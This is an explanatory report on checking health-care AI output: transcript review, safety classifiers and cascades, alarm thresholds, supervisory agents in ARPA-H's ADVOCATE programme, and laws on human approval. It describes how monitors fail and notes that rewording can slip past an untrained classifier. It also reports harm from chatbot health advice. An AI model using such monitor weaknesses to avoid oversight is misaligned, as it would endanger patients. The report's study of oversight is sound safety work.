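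The abstract gives no figure for reviewers' time, so the following is a rough estimate. If a service holds 500 counselling conversations a day and a person needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all takes about 42 hours. If 1% of conversations contain a fault, a tool that matched SafetyScan's results would flag about five, or about 44 if its false alarm rate were 8%. Reviewers would need between 25 minutes and just under four hours to read the flagged conversations, plus time for a sample of unflagged ones.

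*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes a harder test of a similar tool, ASTRA. Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 conversations between a user and an AI therapist, many with more than 30 turns, and made about half of the risky behaviour subtle. Other raters then decided which of eight kinds of risk each conversation contained.

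ASTRA detected every conversation in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, but only 74% of those in which the AI therapist encouraged such thoughts or failed to respond to them properly, and 68% of those in which the AI was rude or otherwise inappropriate. The tool was therefore better at detecting a person in danger than at detecting poor replies from the AI, which is the main purpose of reviewing the AI.

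At least one of ASTRA's eight judgements was wrong in 22 of the 100 conversations. Only 9 of these had an error about self-harm or violence. Clinicians invented the conversations, so a service would need to test the tool on its own transcripts before relying on it to choose which ones people read.

People can also do this work without such tools if the service is small. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of a German mental-health chatbot, two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week to look for inappropriate replies and missed signs of risk. With reviews three or four days apart, a bad reply would wait nearly two days on average before a researcher read it. The researchers did not measure how many faults they missed or how often the chatbot's automatic safety checks were wrong.

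### Harm that nobody outside the company can see

Batch screening requires access to the transcripts, and many people get health advice from chatbots that no health service runs. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he arrived at an emergency department three months later with bromide poisoning, paranoia and hallucinations.

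Accounts of the case often overstate what anyone knows about the conversation. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* reports that ChatGPT told him to make the swap. But his doctors could not verify the exchange, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that he could not recover it. ChatGPT may have recommended eating bromide, or it may have listed bromide as a chemical substitute for some other purpose and he misunderstood. Each possibility would need a different remedy, and nobody can tell which happened without the transcript.

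Kaicheng Yang of Binghamton University and colleagues built on this case in a 2026 paper in *Nature Health*. They argue that doctors usually record their advice in the patient's chart, and regulators have reporting systems for harmful drug effects, but a chatbot conversation may be available only to the user and the company. If the same bad advice harms people in several cities, each hospital sees only one puzzling patient, so nobody notices the pattern.

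Yang went further in Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud*, saying that literally nobody checks this advice. That is too strong as a general claim, because OpenAI has analysed de-identified conversations, at least to count health questions. Counting questions is different from looking for harm, though, and outsiders can't see how thoroughly a company looks. The narrower claim that doctors and regulators have no dependable way to find these errors seems right.

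The researchers want companies to let users retrieve their health conversations and to build a system for reporting and investigating bad advice. They also suggest that policymakers consider extending malpractice liability to the companies. Yang also wants independent monitoring, because he doubts that companies will look hard for faults that could cost them money. Retrieving the conversation would have helped the man's doctors understand what had happened, but only after he was ill. A reporting system would work only if someone connected the illness with the advice, which is difficult when the illness causes confusion.

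When harm develops over months, choosing the right conversations to review matters more than reviewing them quickly. The man took bromide for three months, so a reviewer who found the conversation in the first week and could reach him might have prevented most of the harm. But a reviewer reading a 2% random sample would have had a 98% chance of missing that conversation.

### After a late discovery

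When a reviewer finds an error late, the service has to find out who else received it. In the invented service, a search of the logs might produce 50 names. If each phone call takes ten minutes, staff need about eight hours to reach everyone, so they should start with the people who can still avoid harm. For example, they should call someone who has not yet picked up the wrong prescription before someone who finished taking it last week.

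The message should state what was wrong and what to do now, because a vague notice about "an issue with a recent reply" would worry people without helping them. A call about a trivial error may do more harm than the error did. An anonymous helpline may be able to show a correction only if the person returns.

When a case note contains an error, staff should add a dated correction and send it to everyone who received a copy. If they quietly replaced the sentence, a colleague who had relied on the old version would not understand why her decision was wrong. A social worker should also check whether anyone has acted on the note, because correcting it doesn't reverse a decision already made about a family.

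If the fault could recur, the service can withdraw the feature, or only the part that causes the fault, such as answers about doses. Withdrawal stops further harm immediately but takes help away from people who were using the AI safely. When the National Eating Disorders Association removed Tessa, it was already closing the helpline that people might have called instead. A service should decide in advance who will answer messages if it has to switch off its AI.

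Few services seem well prepared for this. Olisaeloka and colleagues found almost no systematic monitoring of harmful events in the 21 mental-health chatbots they reviewed. A service without such monitoring discovers few harmful events, even late, so it has little to learn from.

### What reading transcripts costs in privacy

If a reviewer at the invented service reads 200 random replies a day and 1% contain an error, they read about 99 acceptable replies for each faulty one. Any of these replies may include a patient's account of an infection, a miscarriage or a violent partner. Sampling risky replies more heavily finds more errors for each patient whose conversation is read, but it also sends the most private conversations to reviewers.

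People who know a stranger may read their messages might leave out details the AI needs to help them. A service that doesn't tell them avoids this problem by deceiving them, and will lose their trust when they find out. Participants in the German study gave informed consent, and the company that provided the chatbot's technology had no access to the de-identified research data. A helpline can hardly ask someone in acute distress to read a consent form, so it needs a short notice and a policy it would be willing to defend in public.

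Anonymising transcripts protects people but makes it harder to contact them about an error, because the reviewer sees only a number. One solution is for a second member of staff to hold the list that links numbers to names, and to use it only when the reviewer reports a possible harm. Removing names also doesn't always hide a person's identity. A message that mentions a small town, a rare disease and a job at the local school may identify its writer to anyone who lives there.

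Screening every conversation with software first can reduce the number that people see. In the counselling example above, reviewers would read between 5 and 44 flagged transcripts a day, plus a small random sample, instead of all 500. The software still processes every conversation, and if an outside company runs it, the service has given another organisation access to the transcripts. Independent monitoring of the kind Yang wants would create the same privacy problem on a much larger scale, unless the monitors worked inside the companies' own systems and took away only their findings.

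## How can a service combine fast checks with slower ones?

A service can use fast software to select which outputs need a slower check, so most people get an answer at once and reviewers spend their time on the selected outputs. The software can select them based on the person's message, before the AI answers, or based on the reply. The service can also release part of a reply immediately and hold only the part that could do harm.

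### Sorting requests by risk

When a message arrives, software can send it straight to a nurse, to the AI with a person approving its reply, or to the AI with only software checks. Simple rules handle the clearest cases, for example by sending every message that mentions chest pain or an overdose to a nurse. For other messages, a classifier can estimate the probability that a person is needed. The patient's record can also change the route. A question about a painkiller might go to the AI for most adults, but to a pharmacist if the patient is pregnant or takes a blood thinner.

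Sorting messages adds almost no delay, because the software can do it while the AI drafts a reply. The software also doesn't need to recognise errors. For example, it can usually identify a message about a dose even if it can't check whether the dose is right.

A service can use error rates to decide which types of reply to hold for review. If a share *b* of one type of reply is faulty, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the faulty ones, the service holds an average of 1/(*bc*) replies for each error it stops. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and 5% of replies about changing a medicine are faulty, the service holds 29 of these replies per error stopped. If 0.2% of replies about appointments are faulty, it holds 714. A wrong dose could easily do 29 times as much harm as a short delay, but a wrong appointment time is unlikely to do 714 times as much.

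Suppose the invented service sends its 2,000 riskiest replies to reviewers, and these contain 60 of the day's 100 errors. At one minute per reply, reviewers spend 33 hours and stop 42 of those 60 errors, so 58 of the 100 still reach users. The errors they stop should be the more dangerous ones, which a simple count doesn't show.

Sorting works badly when the person leaves out or plays down an important detail, as in the shoulder-pain example. A service should therefore send doubtful messages to a human reviewer. It should also sort again after every message, because a patient who begins by asking about a refill may mention fainting four messages later.

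Official targets give some idea of how much misrouting developers expect. Through its ADVOCATE programme, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is paying teams to build AI that treats people with heart failure between visits. The programme's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires the AI to triage appropriately more than 85% of the time in the first year and more than 95% in the second. At 95%, the invented service would misroute 500 messages a day. Many of these might only be routine questions sent to a nurse, but the target doesn't distinguish them from missed emergencies.

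### Cascades

Sorting by request holds every reply to a risky question, even the correct ones. A cascade can be more selective because it checks the reply itself.

In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) tested a cascade of two AI models for healthcare chatbots. A small classifier runs on the same server as the chatbot and estimates the probability that a text breaks the company's rules. If the estimate is inconclusive, the server sends the text over the internet to a larger model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The classifier averaged 39 milliseconds per text and the larger model averaged 569. Both researchers work for Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini.

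Their main test used 1,000 texts for an imaginary healthcare company. Half broke one of four rules by revealing a patient's identity, giving a diagnosis or prescription, using language too difficult for a ten-year-old, or agreeing with criticism of the clinic. The other half obeyed all four. The researchers matched the texts in length so the classifier couldn't use length as a clue.

Each model did well alone, and they never misclassified the same text. Having the larger model review whatever the small one flagged eliminated false alarms, but this arrangement missed more violations than either model did alone.

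| Which texts the larger model reviews | Violations missed, out of 500 | Share of texts it reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0% |
| All | 7 | 100% |
| Those with a risk score of 0.5 or more | 16 | 49.3% |
| Those with a risk score of 0.05 or more | 8 | 51.7% |
| Those from 0.20 to 0.80 | 3 | 1.9% |
| Those from 0.10 to 0.90 | 3 | 3.1% |
| Those from 0.05 to 0.95 | 6 | 6.2% |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the cascade missed the 9 violations that the small classifier did not flag, plus 7 that it flagged but the larger model cleared. The two models' misses add up because the software blocks a text only if both models flag it.

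The better designs use two thresholds for the small classifier's score. The software releases a text that scores below the lower threshold, blocks one that reaches the upper threshold, and consults the larger model only for scores in between. The larger model therefore can't overrule the small classifier's most confident detections. The widest band between thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, did worse than the narrower ones because it gave the larger model more chances to clear real violations.

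If the larger model reviews 1.9% of texts, the average delay should be about 50 milliseconds, though each text it reviews takes about 0.6 seconds. This estimate comes from separate timings. Broyde and Joshi simulated the cascade from stored results rather than running it in a live service. They timed the small classifier on a laptop handling one text at a time, so a busy hospital server could be faster or slower.

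The small classifier also needed training on examples of the rules. Without it, its accuracy on the main test fell from 98.9% to 86.8%. In another test, a version without this training caught 79% of requests for unethical or harmful medical help, with a 5% false alarm rate. When the test was rebuilt without giveaway words such as "fake" and "without", it caught only 53%, apparently because it had relied on those words. If a service skips the training, people could get past its quick check by accident, just by wording things differently.

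For some rules, the first check doesn't need AI. In one test, pattern-matching software correctly classified 98.5% of texts by whether they contained names, dates or record numbers, and took 0.05 milliseconds.

The test texts were cleaner than a clinic's would be. AI wrote many of them, clinicians did not review them all, and each violating text in the main test broke only one rule. Violations would also be much rarer in practice. The best cascades raised no false alarms on 500 acceptable texts, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would block about 60 good replies a day in the invented service. More importantly, none of the four rules covers whether a statement is true, and the general guard models have the same limitation.

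### A planned cascade for heart care

Under ADVOCATE, Stanford University is to develop a "supervisory agent", an AI system that monitors the AI treating patients. ARPA-H describes a cascade that checks clinical judgements in three stages, each using more computing than the last: a filter for outliers, rule-based screening, and an auditing agent that does in-depth research. People will be able to inspect the system's reasons for its verdict on each claim.

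ARPA-H has published little about how the stages will divide the work, so this example is partly a guess. Suppose a patient gains three kilograms in two days, and the treating AI proposes a higher dose of a drug that removes fluid. The filter might flag the weight or the proposed dose as unusual. The rules might check whether the dose exceeds a maximum and whether the patient has had a recent kidney test. The auditing agent might then check the AI's reasons against the chart and treatment guidelines.

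According to the solicitation, the supervisor must decide whether an action can proceed or needs a clinician's review. It must also be able to stop the treating AI and switch it to a safe mode if the AI's reasoning deteriorates. ARPA-H says it wants to move beyond clinicians approving every output.

The supervisor must respond within three seconds at the end of the first year and within one second a year later. In-depth research will probably take longer, so Stanford may have to either hold some actions while the audit runs or audit them afterwards. A delay of several minutes would hardly matter for a dose change due the next morning.

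The supervisor's accuracy target may be less demanding than it sounds. By the second year, the supervisor must correctly judge the treating AI's accuracy more than 95% of the time, while the treating AI must make serious errors less than 3% of the time. If only serious errors counted, a supervisor that approved everything would be right more than 97% of the time. Separate targets for missed errors and false alarms would be more informative.

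ARPA-H wants different teams to develop the treating AI and its supervisor independently, partly so that the supervisor doesn't simply agree with the treating AI. This should help, but the teams must build on existing AI models, so the two systems could still share weaknesses.

All of this is still a plan. ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026 and has published no results. The first independent tests, with simulated patients, are due about nine months into the programme. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the treating AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

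### Setting the alarm threshold

Broyde and Joshi chose round numbers for their thresholds. A service can instead choose an acceptable error rate and calculate the threshold from examples that people have labelled. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for software that monitors a text as the AI writes it.

After each sentence or message, a checking model scores how likely the text so far is to be safe. The software raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, λ. A higher λ produces more alarms, both correct and false.

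To limit false alarms, the service collects *n* conversations that people have judged acceptable, runs the checking model on them and records each conversation's lowest score. For any value of λ, it can then count the number *k* of these conversations that would have triggered an alarm. If the highest acceptable false alarm rate is ε, the service chooses the largest λ for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

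With 199 acceptable conversations and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 9. If the next acceptable conversation comes from the same source as the other 199, its lowest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200. The conversation triggers an alarm only if that score is among the ten lowest, which has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of happening.

The method uses each conversation's lowest score, so the 5% limit covers the whole conversation. This keeps false alarms from adding up over many separate checks.

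A service can limit missed errors in the same way. It collects faulty conversations, counts how many would not trigger an alarm (*k*), and chooses the smallest λ that satisfies the formula. But with a single threshold, it can fix only one of the two rates in advance. The other depends on how well the checking model separates good text from bad. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on missed errors in a test on maths problems, the false alarm rate was high. A limit on false alarms alone does not ensure that errors are caught, because software that never raises an alarm would meet it.

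The formula limits the false alarm rate only on average. If many clinics each labelled their own 199 conversations, their rates would average no more than 5%, but some would exceed that limit. A stricter version of the method replaces the left side of the formula with an upper confidence bound so that, for example, at least 95% of clinics stay within the limit. This version usually needs more examples and produces a more cautious threshold.

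Finding enough faulty examples may be the hardest part. To limit missed errors to 1%, the basic method needs at least 99 faulty replies, even if the software catches every one. In the invented service, where 1% of replies are faulty, a reviewer would have to read about 9,900 replies to find that many, which would take 165 hours. The stricter version, at 95% confidence, needs at least 299 faulty replies and about 500 hours of reading. A service could save time by writing faulty examples itself, but the guarantee would then apply only to errors like the ones it wrote.

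The labelled examples must come from the same mix of cases that the software will meet in use. A new version of the AI, a flu outbreak or an influx of patients who write in another language could each change that mix. The labels must also be right, and reviewers who overlook most errors will label many faulty replies as acceptable. Even when both conditions are met, the limit applies to all users together, so a service could miss 5% of errors overall and 20% among people who write in a second language.

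In tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations, both versions of the method kept error rates within the chosen limits. The number of faults the software caught depended heavily on the checking model. A model trained for one set of harmful texts caught nearly all of them, but Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another set. On the maths problems, the software typically flagged a wrong solution about halfway through, so a person reading along would already have seen the first half. None of the tests used clinical text.

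### Holding back the part that matters

Much of what an AI writes to a patient consists of questions, acknowledgements and general information. A service can send those parts immediately and hold only diagnoses, doses and reassurance for a slower check.

Google tested this arrangement in its g-AMIE study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). The AI interviewed patients by text about their symptoms and history but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It then wrote a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a proposed plan, which a primary-care doctor later reviewed and edited. The doctor decided what to tell the patient.

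Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and the researchers compared the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who, like the AI, weren't allowed to give advice. The AI's interviews, summaries and proposed plans received better ratings, as did the final decisions after a doctor's review. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, because they can normally give advice when they interview a patient. Ratings of overall quality also don't show how often a reviewing doctor would catch a serious mistake in the AI's plan.

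This saves time mainly because the doctor reviews each conversation once instead of approving every reply. If the invented service's 10,000 replies came from 500 conversations and each review took five minutes, reviewers would need 42 hours a day instead of 167. The patient could also answer the AI's questions without waiting between them, which would make this practical on a voice call. But a doctor who reads only the summary depends on the AI to have asked the right questions and reported the answers accurately, so she should at least be able to open the full conversation.

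Urgent advice needs an exception. If a patient describes a possible heart attack, the AI should tell them to call an ambulance immediately and alert a person as well.

A service can also hold back the AI's proposed actions for checking while the conversation continues. Updoc, another company in ADVOCATE, plans to do this for patients with heart failure. According to ARPA-H, clinicians will build rules that check every action the AI proposes against approved protocols before the system carries it out. For instance, if the AI proposes a higher dose, the rules could block it unless the patient's latest potassium result is recent and within range.

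Updoc already has a simpler product for insulin. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the method of adjusting the dose. One part of the software handles the conversation with the patient, and another calculates the instructions from the clinician's settings. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", so the clearance is not evidence that patients did better.

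Heart failure will require more rules because treatment combines several drugs. Atman Health (2026), which is developing a competing system for ADVOCATE, says its rules engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and makes every clinical decision outside the language model. Pennic (2026) reports in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M* that Updoc's system will have to go through trials comparing it with cardiologists and ordinary care. Neither company has published results for its ADVOCATE system.

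Fixed rules prevent the language model from inventing a dose, but they can still calculate one from wrong information. Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, points out that the model might miss a symptom of low blood sugar or record a number in the wrong unit. Shrestha's firm helps companies obtain clearance for such products, so he has some incentive to describe the problem as manageable. One simple precaution is to read important numbers back to the patient before using them.

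Rules that check proposed actions also miss cases where the AI should have acted and didn't. If a patient mentions waking up breathless and the AI proposes no action, the rules have nothing to check. ARPA-H requires Stanford's supervisor to assess the risk of inaction as well, which is probably one of its harder tasks.

### Comparing designs

The table compares several designs for the invented service. In every design that uses the software, it flags 5% of acceptable replies and, except in the last row, 90% of faulty ones.

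| Design | Replies held for a person | Reviewing time a day | Errors that reach users a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every reply | 10,000 | 167 hours | 30 |
| People check the 2,000 riskiest replies | 2,000 | 33 hours | 58 |
| Software flags replies and people check the flags | 585 | 9.75 hours | 37 |
| The same, plus a 2% random audit of unflagged replies | 585 | 12.9 hours | 37 |
| Software with 50% sensitivity flags replies and people check the flags | 545 | 9.1 hours | 65 |

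The calculation assumes that each check takes one minute, that all errors are equally serious, and that reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see and correct those without adding new ones. It also assumes that the checks fail independently, meaning an error the software misses is no harder for a person to spot than any other.

Some of these assumptions are generous. The software's 90% and 5% are hypothetical for clinical errors, and the 70% catch rate assumed for reviewers is about twice what doctors achieved in the simulation with planted errors. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors they saw, 67 errors would reach users when people check everything and 70 when they check only flagged outputs. Checking only flagged outputs would then save even more reviewing time for each extra error let through.

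When people check the replies that the software flags, 37 errors still reach users. The software misses 10 of them and the reviewers overlook the other 27, so the service could gain more from better reviewing than from better software. With only 585 replies to check, it could allow five minutes for each, enough time to open the chart, which would take 49 hours of staff time a day. If the extra time raised the reviewers' catch rate to 90%, 19 errors would reach users, fewer than when people check all 10,000 replies for a minute each.

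This doesn't work with the weaker software. At 50% sensitivity, half of the errors never reach a reviewer, so at least 50 a day get through however careful the reviewers are.

The random audit takes 3.1 hours a day and stops no errors, but it can show when the software starts missing more of them. It finds about one missed error a week at the software's current sensitivity of 90%, and would find about five if sensitivity fell to 50%. Two weeks of audits would usually be enough to notice that change, which reviewers who see only flagged replies could easily miss.

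A service would also have to pay for more hours than the table shows. If flags arrive evenly over day and night, one reviewer is busy about 40% of the time, and a flagged reply waits less than two minutes on average. But somebody has to be on duty at all hours, which takes three eight-hour shifts a day.

The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Software and people may both find a misspelled drug name easy to spot and a missing warning hard. In the extreme case, the software flags every error that reviewers can recognise. Reviewers who check the flags then catch 70 of the 90 flagged errors, and only 30 errors a day reach users. Ten of those 30 are errors the software missed, and the weekly audits would not find them because the reviewers can't recognise them either.

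## When does the law require a person to approve AI output?

Few laws require a person to approve AI output before it is released, and the ones that do mostly concern psychotherapy. Other rules for health AI require only that a professional can step in, or that somebody monitors the system over time.

Only a duty to approve each output requires a person to check it before release. Under that duty, staff at the invented service would have to read all 10,000 replies a day. If the law instead required the ability to intervene, the service would have to give staff the information and authority to overrule or stop the AI, but they could let any given reply go out unread. If the law required monitoring, reading a sample the next day might be enough.

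The table compares the main rules. In California's law names, AB means Assembly Bill and SB means Senate Bill.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must do it | When | Must a person approve each output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy Act | Review and approval of AI-written treatment plans and recommendations | The licensed therapist | Before using them | Yes |
| NHS England guidance on AI note-taking | A check of each drafted note | The clinician | Before relying on the note | Yes, but as guidance |
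| California AB 3030 | A notice on AI-written clinical messages, or a review | The clinic, or a licensed provider for the review | With each message | Only to omit the notice |
| California AB 1979 | Room for professionals to use their own judgement | The clinic | During care, from January 2027 | No |
| California SB 243 | A protocol against suicide and self-harm content | The chatbot's operator | Whenever the chatbot is in use | No |
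| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight and monitoring | The developer and the organisation using the system | During use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review | Evidence of a product's safety and performance | The manufacturer, then FDA | Before sale | No |

### Where a person must approve

Illinois has the clearest approval duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations without their "review and approval". Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The official listing, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), showed no amendment in December 2025, and a legal comparison from October 2026 describes the same terms.

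The Act bans some uses of AI even when a therapist approves the output. AI may not interact directly with clients in any therapeutic communication, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A therapist may therefore approve an AI-written treatment plan but may not let a chatbot comfort a client, even if she reads every message soon afterwards, as the Therabot team did.

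The Act also stops therapists from using AI to "detect emotions or mental states", even if a person reviews the output. Read literally, this ban could cover software that searches a client's messages for suicidal thoughts, which might remove one of the few checks fast enough to help in a crisis. The regulator may well read it more narrowly.

The rule for therapy notes is looser. AI may prepare them as long as the therapist keeps full responsibility for them, and the Act does not require a separate approval step. If the AI records or transcribes the session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent.

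Other states have different rules. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but the laws it calls bans are very different. According to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, Tennessee only prohibits presenting AI as a therapist, while Nevada also prohibits making AI mental-health chatbots available and generally limits therapists to using AI for administrative work. Colorado and Maine let AI draft treatment plans if a clinician reviews and approves them. Utah expressly permits mental-health chatbots that disclose they are AI, and has separately waived licensing rules for its prescription pilot.

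Outside therapy, NHS England asks clinicians in its 2025 guidance on AI note-taking to check each draft, and correct it where necessary, before relying on it. It also expects organisations to keep monitoring the product once it is in use. The guidance is not a statute, but a hospital that ignored it would probably struggle to defend itself after a harmful error.

### A notice that review can replace

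The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) makes human review of AI-generated messages to patients optional. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) explains that the notice must appear prominently at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat. In audio, the patient must hear it. A clinic can therefore run a live chat without human approval, as long as the notice stays on the screen.

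A May 2026 copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database, shows no amendment since 2024. The legislature's summary of AB 1979, which the governor signed in September 2026, still describes the notice duty as existing law.

### The ability to intervene

AB 1979 originally came much closer to requiring a person to approve AI output than it did in its final form. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a decision-support system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when "reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output.

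The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), requires only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the law more strictly, as requiring professionals to exercise independent judgement. A nurse who accepts every draft without opening the chart may still have had the ability to exercise it.

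From January 2027, a second, stricter part of the law bars clinics from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A clinic would probably break this rule if it let an AI diagnose patients and send them the results with nobody else involved. The clinic would have to involve a professional at some point, though the summary does not specify that the professional must approve each output before release. Documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement are exempt.

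The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI medical devices and AI that triages emergency patients or assesses eligibility for public benefits. Article 14, which mentions automation bias by name, requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system.

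The Act requires people to confirm individual results in one case. At least two people must generally verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not write a comparable rule for medical advice.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

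### Protocols, product review and monitoring

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes chatbots used solely for customer service, such as a clinic's appointment bot. The law might cover an AI coach that chats with lonely clients every evening.

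According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), operators may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. In practice, software has to do much of this during the conversation, so SB 243 pushes operators towards real-time screening without requiring a person to approve anything.

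Operators must also publish the protocol and report the number of crisis referrals every year, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. The reports begin in July 2027. The number of referrals is a limited measure of safety because it could rise if more users are in danger or if the software raises more false alarms. It also leaves out users in crisis whom the software missed.

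In September 2026, California added protections for children with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Operators will have to assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). They will also need independent child-safety audits, Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports. An auditor may find a fault that the operator missed or chose not to look for, but only after children have used the chatbot.

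SB 503 sets the monitoring duty for decision-support systems. From January 2027, developers and health providers must try to identify systems that could worsen access, care or outcomes for people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Providers must then monitor the effects, according to Holland & Knight. A small random sample could take months to reveal a difference between groups, as the earlier sampling calculations showed. The EU AI Act's monitoring duty is broader. Developers of high-risk systems must collect performance data throughout a system's life, and organisations that use these systems must monitor them and report serious incidents.

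The FDA's main check comes before a product goes on sale. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if it is intended for health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A chatbot that gives treatment advice directly to patients does not qualify for that exemption. If its intended use makes it a device, the FDA assesses the product and does not generally require a clinician to approve each reply. Updoc's insulin software is one example. A chatbot offered only as a source of general information may fall outside this review.

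FDA is also testing an approach that relies more on monitoring. In July 2026 it selected participants for a pilot called TEMPO, which National Law Review links to the use of an AI device in certain Medicare treatments. Under the plan, manufacturers can ask FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and report data on how their devices perform.

### Whether the exemption rewards good review

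AB 3030 gives clinics a reason to have providers review messages, because a message that a provider has read and reviewed doesn't need the notice. But the exemption doesn't require a review thorough enough to catch errors. A provider who spends ten seconds on a draft and one who checks it against the chart can both claim to have reviewed it.

Omitting the notice from reviewed messages could leave some patients worse informed. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors, most faulty messages still go out, without the notice that might have made patients cautious. A clinic that doesn't mind including the notice also has little reason to review, because reviewing 10,000 messages a day takes 167 staff hours, while adding a standard sentence takes almost none.

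Supporters reasonably reply that even poor review probably protects patients more than a notice does. To do as well, a notice would have to lead patients to catch a third of the errors themselves, and patients can rarely tell when a fluent message has misreported a test result. Reviewers also risk losing their licences. Notices on every message would soon become easy to ignore, which is a reason to reserve them for messages nobody has read. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), which records the board's support for the bill, notes an amendment that limited the notice to messages involving clinical information.

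This reply justifies rewarding review, but not rewarding all review equally. A stricter exemption could apply only to clinics that test their reviewers with planted errors and meet a minimum detection rate. Clinics can also keep the notice on reviewed messages, since the law permits but doesn't require them to omit it.

Review also affects who takes the blame for harm. If a clinician approves a harmful draft, the company that built or chose the AI can argue that her failure to stop it was the real cause. Another California bill, AB 2575, would have barred that argument and protected staff from retaliation for declining to follow an AI's output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026, objecting to its standard of evidence and to having the labour commissioner decide questions that require medical expertise. Without such a rule, a company has some incentive to have a person approve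 AI output even if she has no time to review it properly.

### What happens when approval is a condition of service

A ban on unreviewed output can remove a service altogether. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, an aggregator's summary, reports that the chatbot company Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited for the rules to be clarified. Blocking access did not make therapists available to people who were using Ash because they had no therapist available.

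People may have turned to a general chatbot instead. The Illinois Act exempts public self-help materials and educational resources that do not claim to offer therapy, and a general chatbot's maker could argue that its product falls outside the ban. The law might therefore move people from a product designed for mental health to one that was not.

A version of California's SB 903 required a licensed professional to review and approve AI's therapeutic decisions, recommendations, diagnoses and treatment plans, as well as triage and screening (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told Jefferson Public Radio that this put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster (*As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, partly because it would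 have required direct approval of routine screening decisions.

The size of that bottleneck depends on how the clinic would otherwise screen patients. Suppose it screens 200 new patients a day, and a clinician needs five minutes to approve each AI assessment or 30 minutes to do one herself. Approval takes about 17 hours a day that clinicians could have spent on therapy, but the same screening would take 100 hours without AI. The bill would have reduced the time saved from 100 hours a day to about 83. The overnight wait for approval is harder to avoid.

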